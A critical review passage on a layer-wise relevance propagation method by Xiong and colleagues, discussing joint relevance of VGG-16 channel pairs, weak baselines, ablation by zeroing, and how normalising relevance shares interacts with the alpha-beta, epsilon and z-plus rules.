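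For VGG-16's channel pairs, a correlation of 0.53 corresponds to about 28% of the variation in joint contribution. Part of the rest may come from the test itself, because two channels can interact without a path between them. Suppose an input a feeds only h1, and the output is ReLU(h1 + h2 − 3), with h1 and h2 both equal to 2. The output is 1, and removing a, h2 or both lowers it to 0. The joint contribution of a and h2 is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, although no path connects a to h2. This can happen in VGG-16's two fully connected layers with ReLU above layer 28, so even a perfect trace of paths wouldn't reach a correlation of 1.

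The other methods in the table were easy to beat. Adding separate LRP scores gives a high value to every pair that includes one very relevant channel, even if the two channels are unrelated. Removing both channels measures the effect of all paths through at least one of them, while joint relevance counts only paths through both. Activations don't depend on the class. Xiong and colleagues chose these baselines because no other method scored arbitrary combinations across layers, but the product of the two separate relevances would have been a more demanding comparison. For neighbouring layers, the contribution along the edge multiplied by the gradient above it would also have been more demanding.

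The advantage nearly disappears for clusters. There are only 64 pairs of large clusters, and the clusters in many of those pairs probably interact, so separate scores already capture much of the pattern. The gap between 0.399 and 0.344 is small for a test on 100 photographs, especially since the researchers report only averages. The test is large enough to establish the much bigger difference for channel pairs in this network, but it doesn't show whether that difference holds in other layers or architectures.

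The usual doubt about setting channels to zero is greater here, because the formula for a pair uses three altered outputs. Replacing channels with their average activations, or with activations from another photograph, would show how much the correlations depend on the use of zeros.

### When shares can be normalised

Normalisation makes scores comparable across layers, which matters most when inputs enter a network at different depths. Xiong and colleagues showed this with a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. They trained it on 100-step sequences in which only step 80 determined the answer. With α = 1.5 and β = 0, the alpha-beta rule multiplied the total relevance by 1.5 at every step backward, so the earliest steps received enormous scores. Dividing by the total in each layer removed this growth, and step 80 then had the highest relevance. This experiment exaggerates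 the problem, because the usual rules for VGG-16 already roughly conserve relevance.

The measure calculates each share by dividing a contribution by the sum of all contributions to the same neuron. That sum must be positive, and so must the sum of the output relevances. LRP-0 breaks the first condition at many inactive neurons, but these receive no relevance, so their shares don't matter.

The measure can also fail for active neurons, because it leaves biases out of the sum. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 1 and −2 and a bias of 3. Its value is 2, so it is active, but its contributions add up to −1. Dividing by −1 gives shares of −1 and 2, so the input that raised the neuron receives negative relevance and the input that lowered it receives positive relevance. Z-plus would give shares of 1 and 0.

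Normalising also undoes the epsilon rule's damping, because dividing a neuron's shares by their total restores them to their LRP-0 values, apart from the bias. In the VGG-16 experiments, the convolutional layers used the z-plus rule, which kept the sums from becoming negative. The fully connected layers used the epsilon rule, which allows negative sums and, once normalised, no longer limits the large shares that arise when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.
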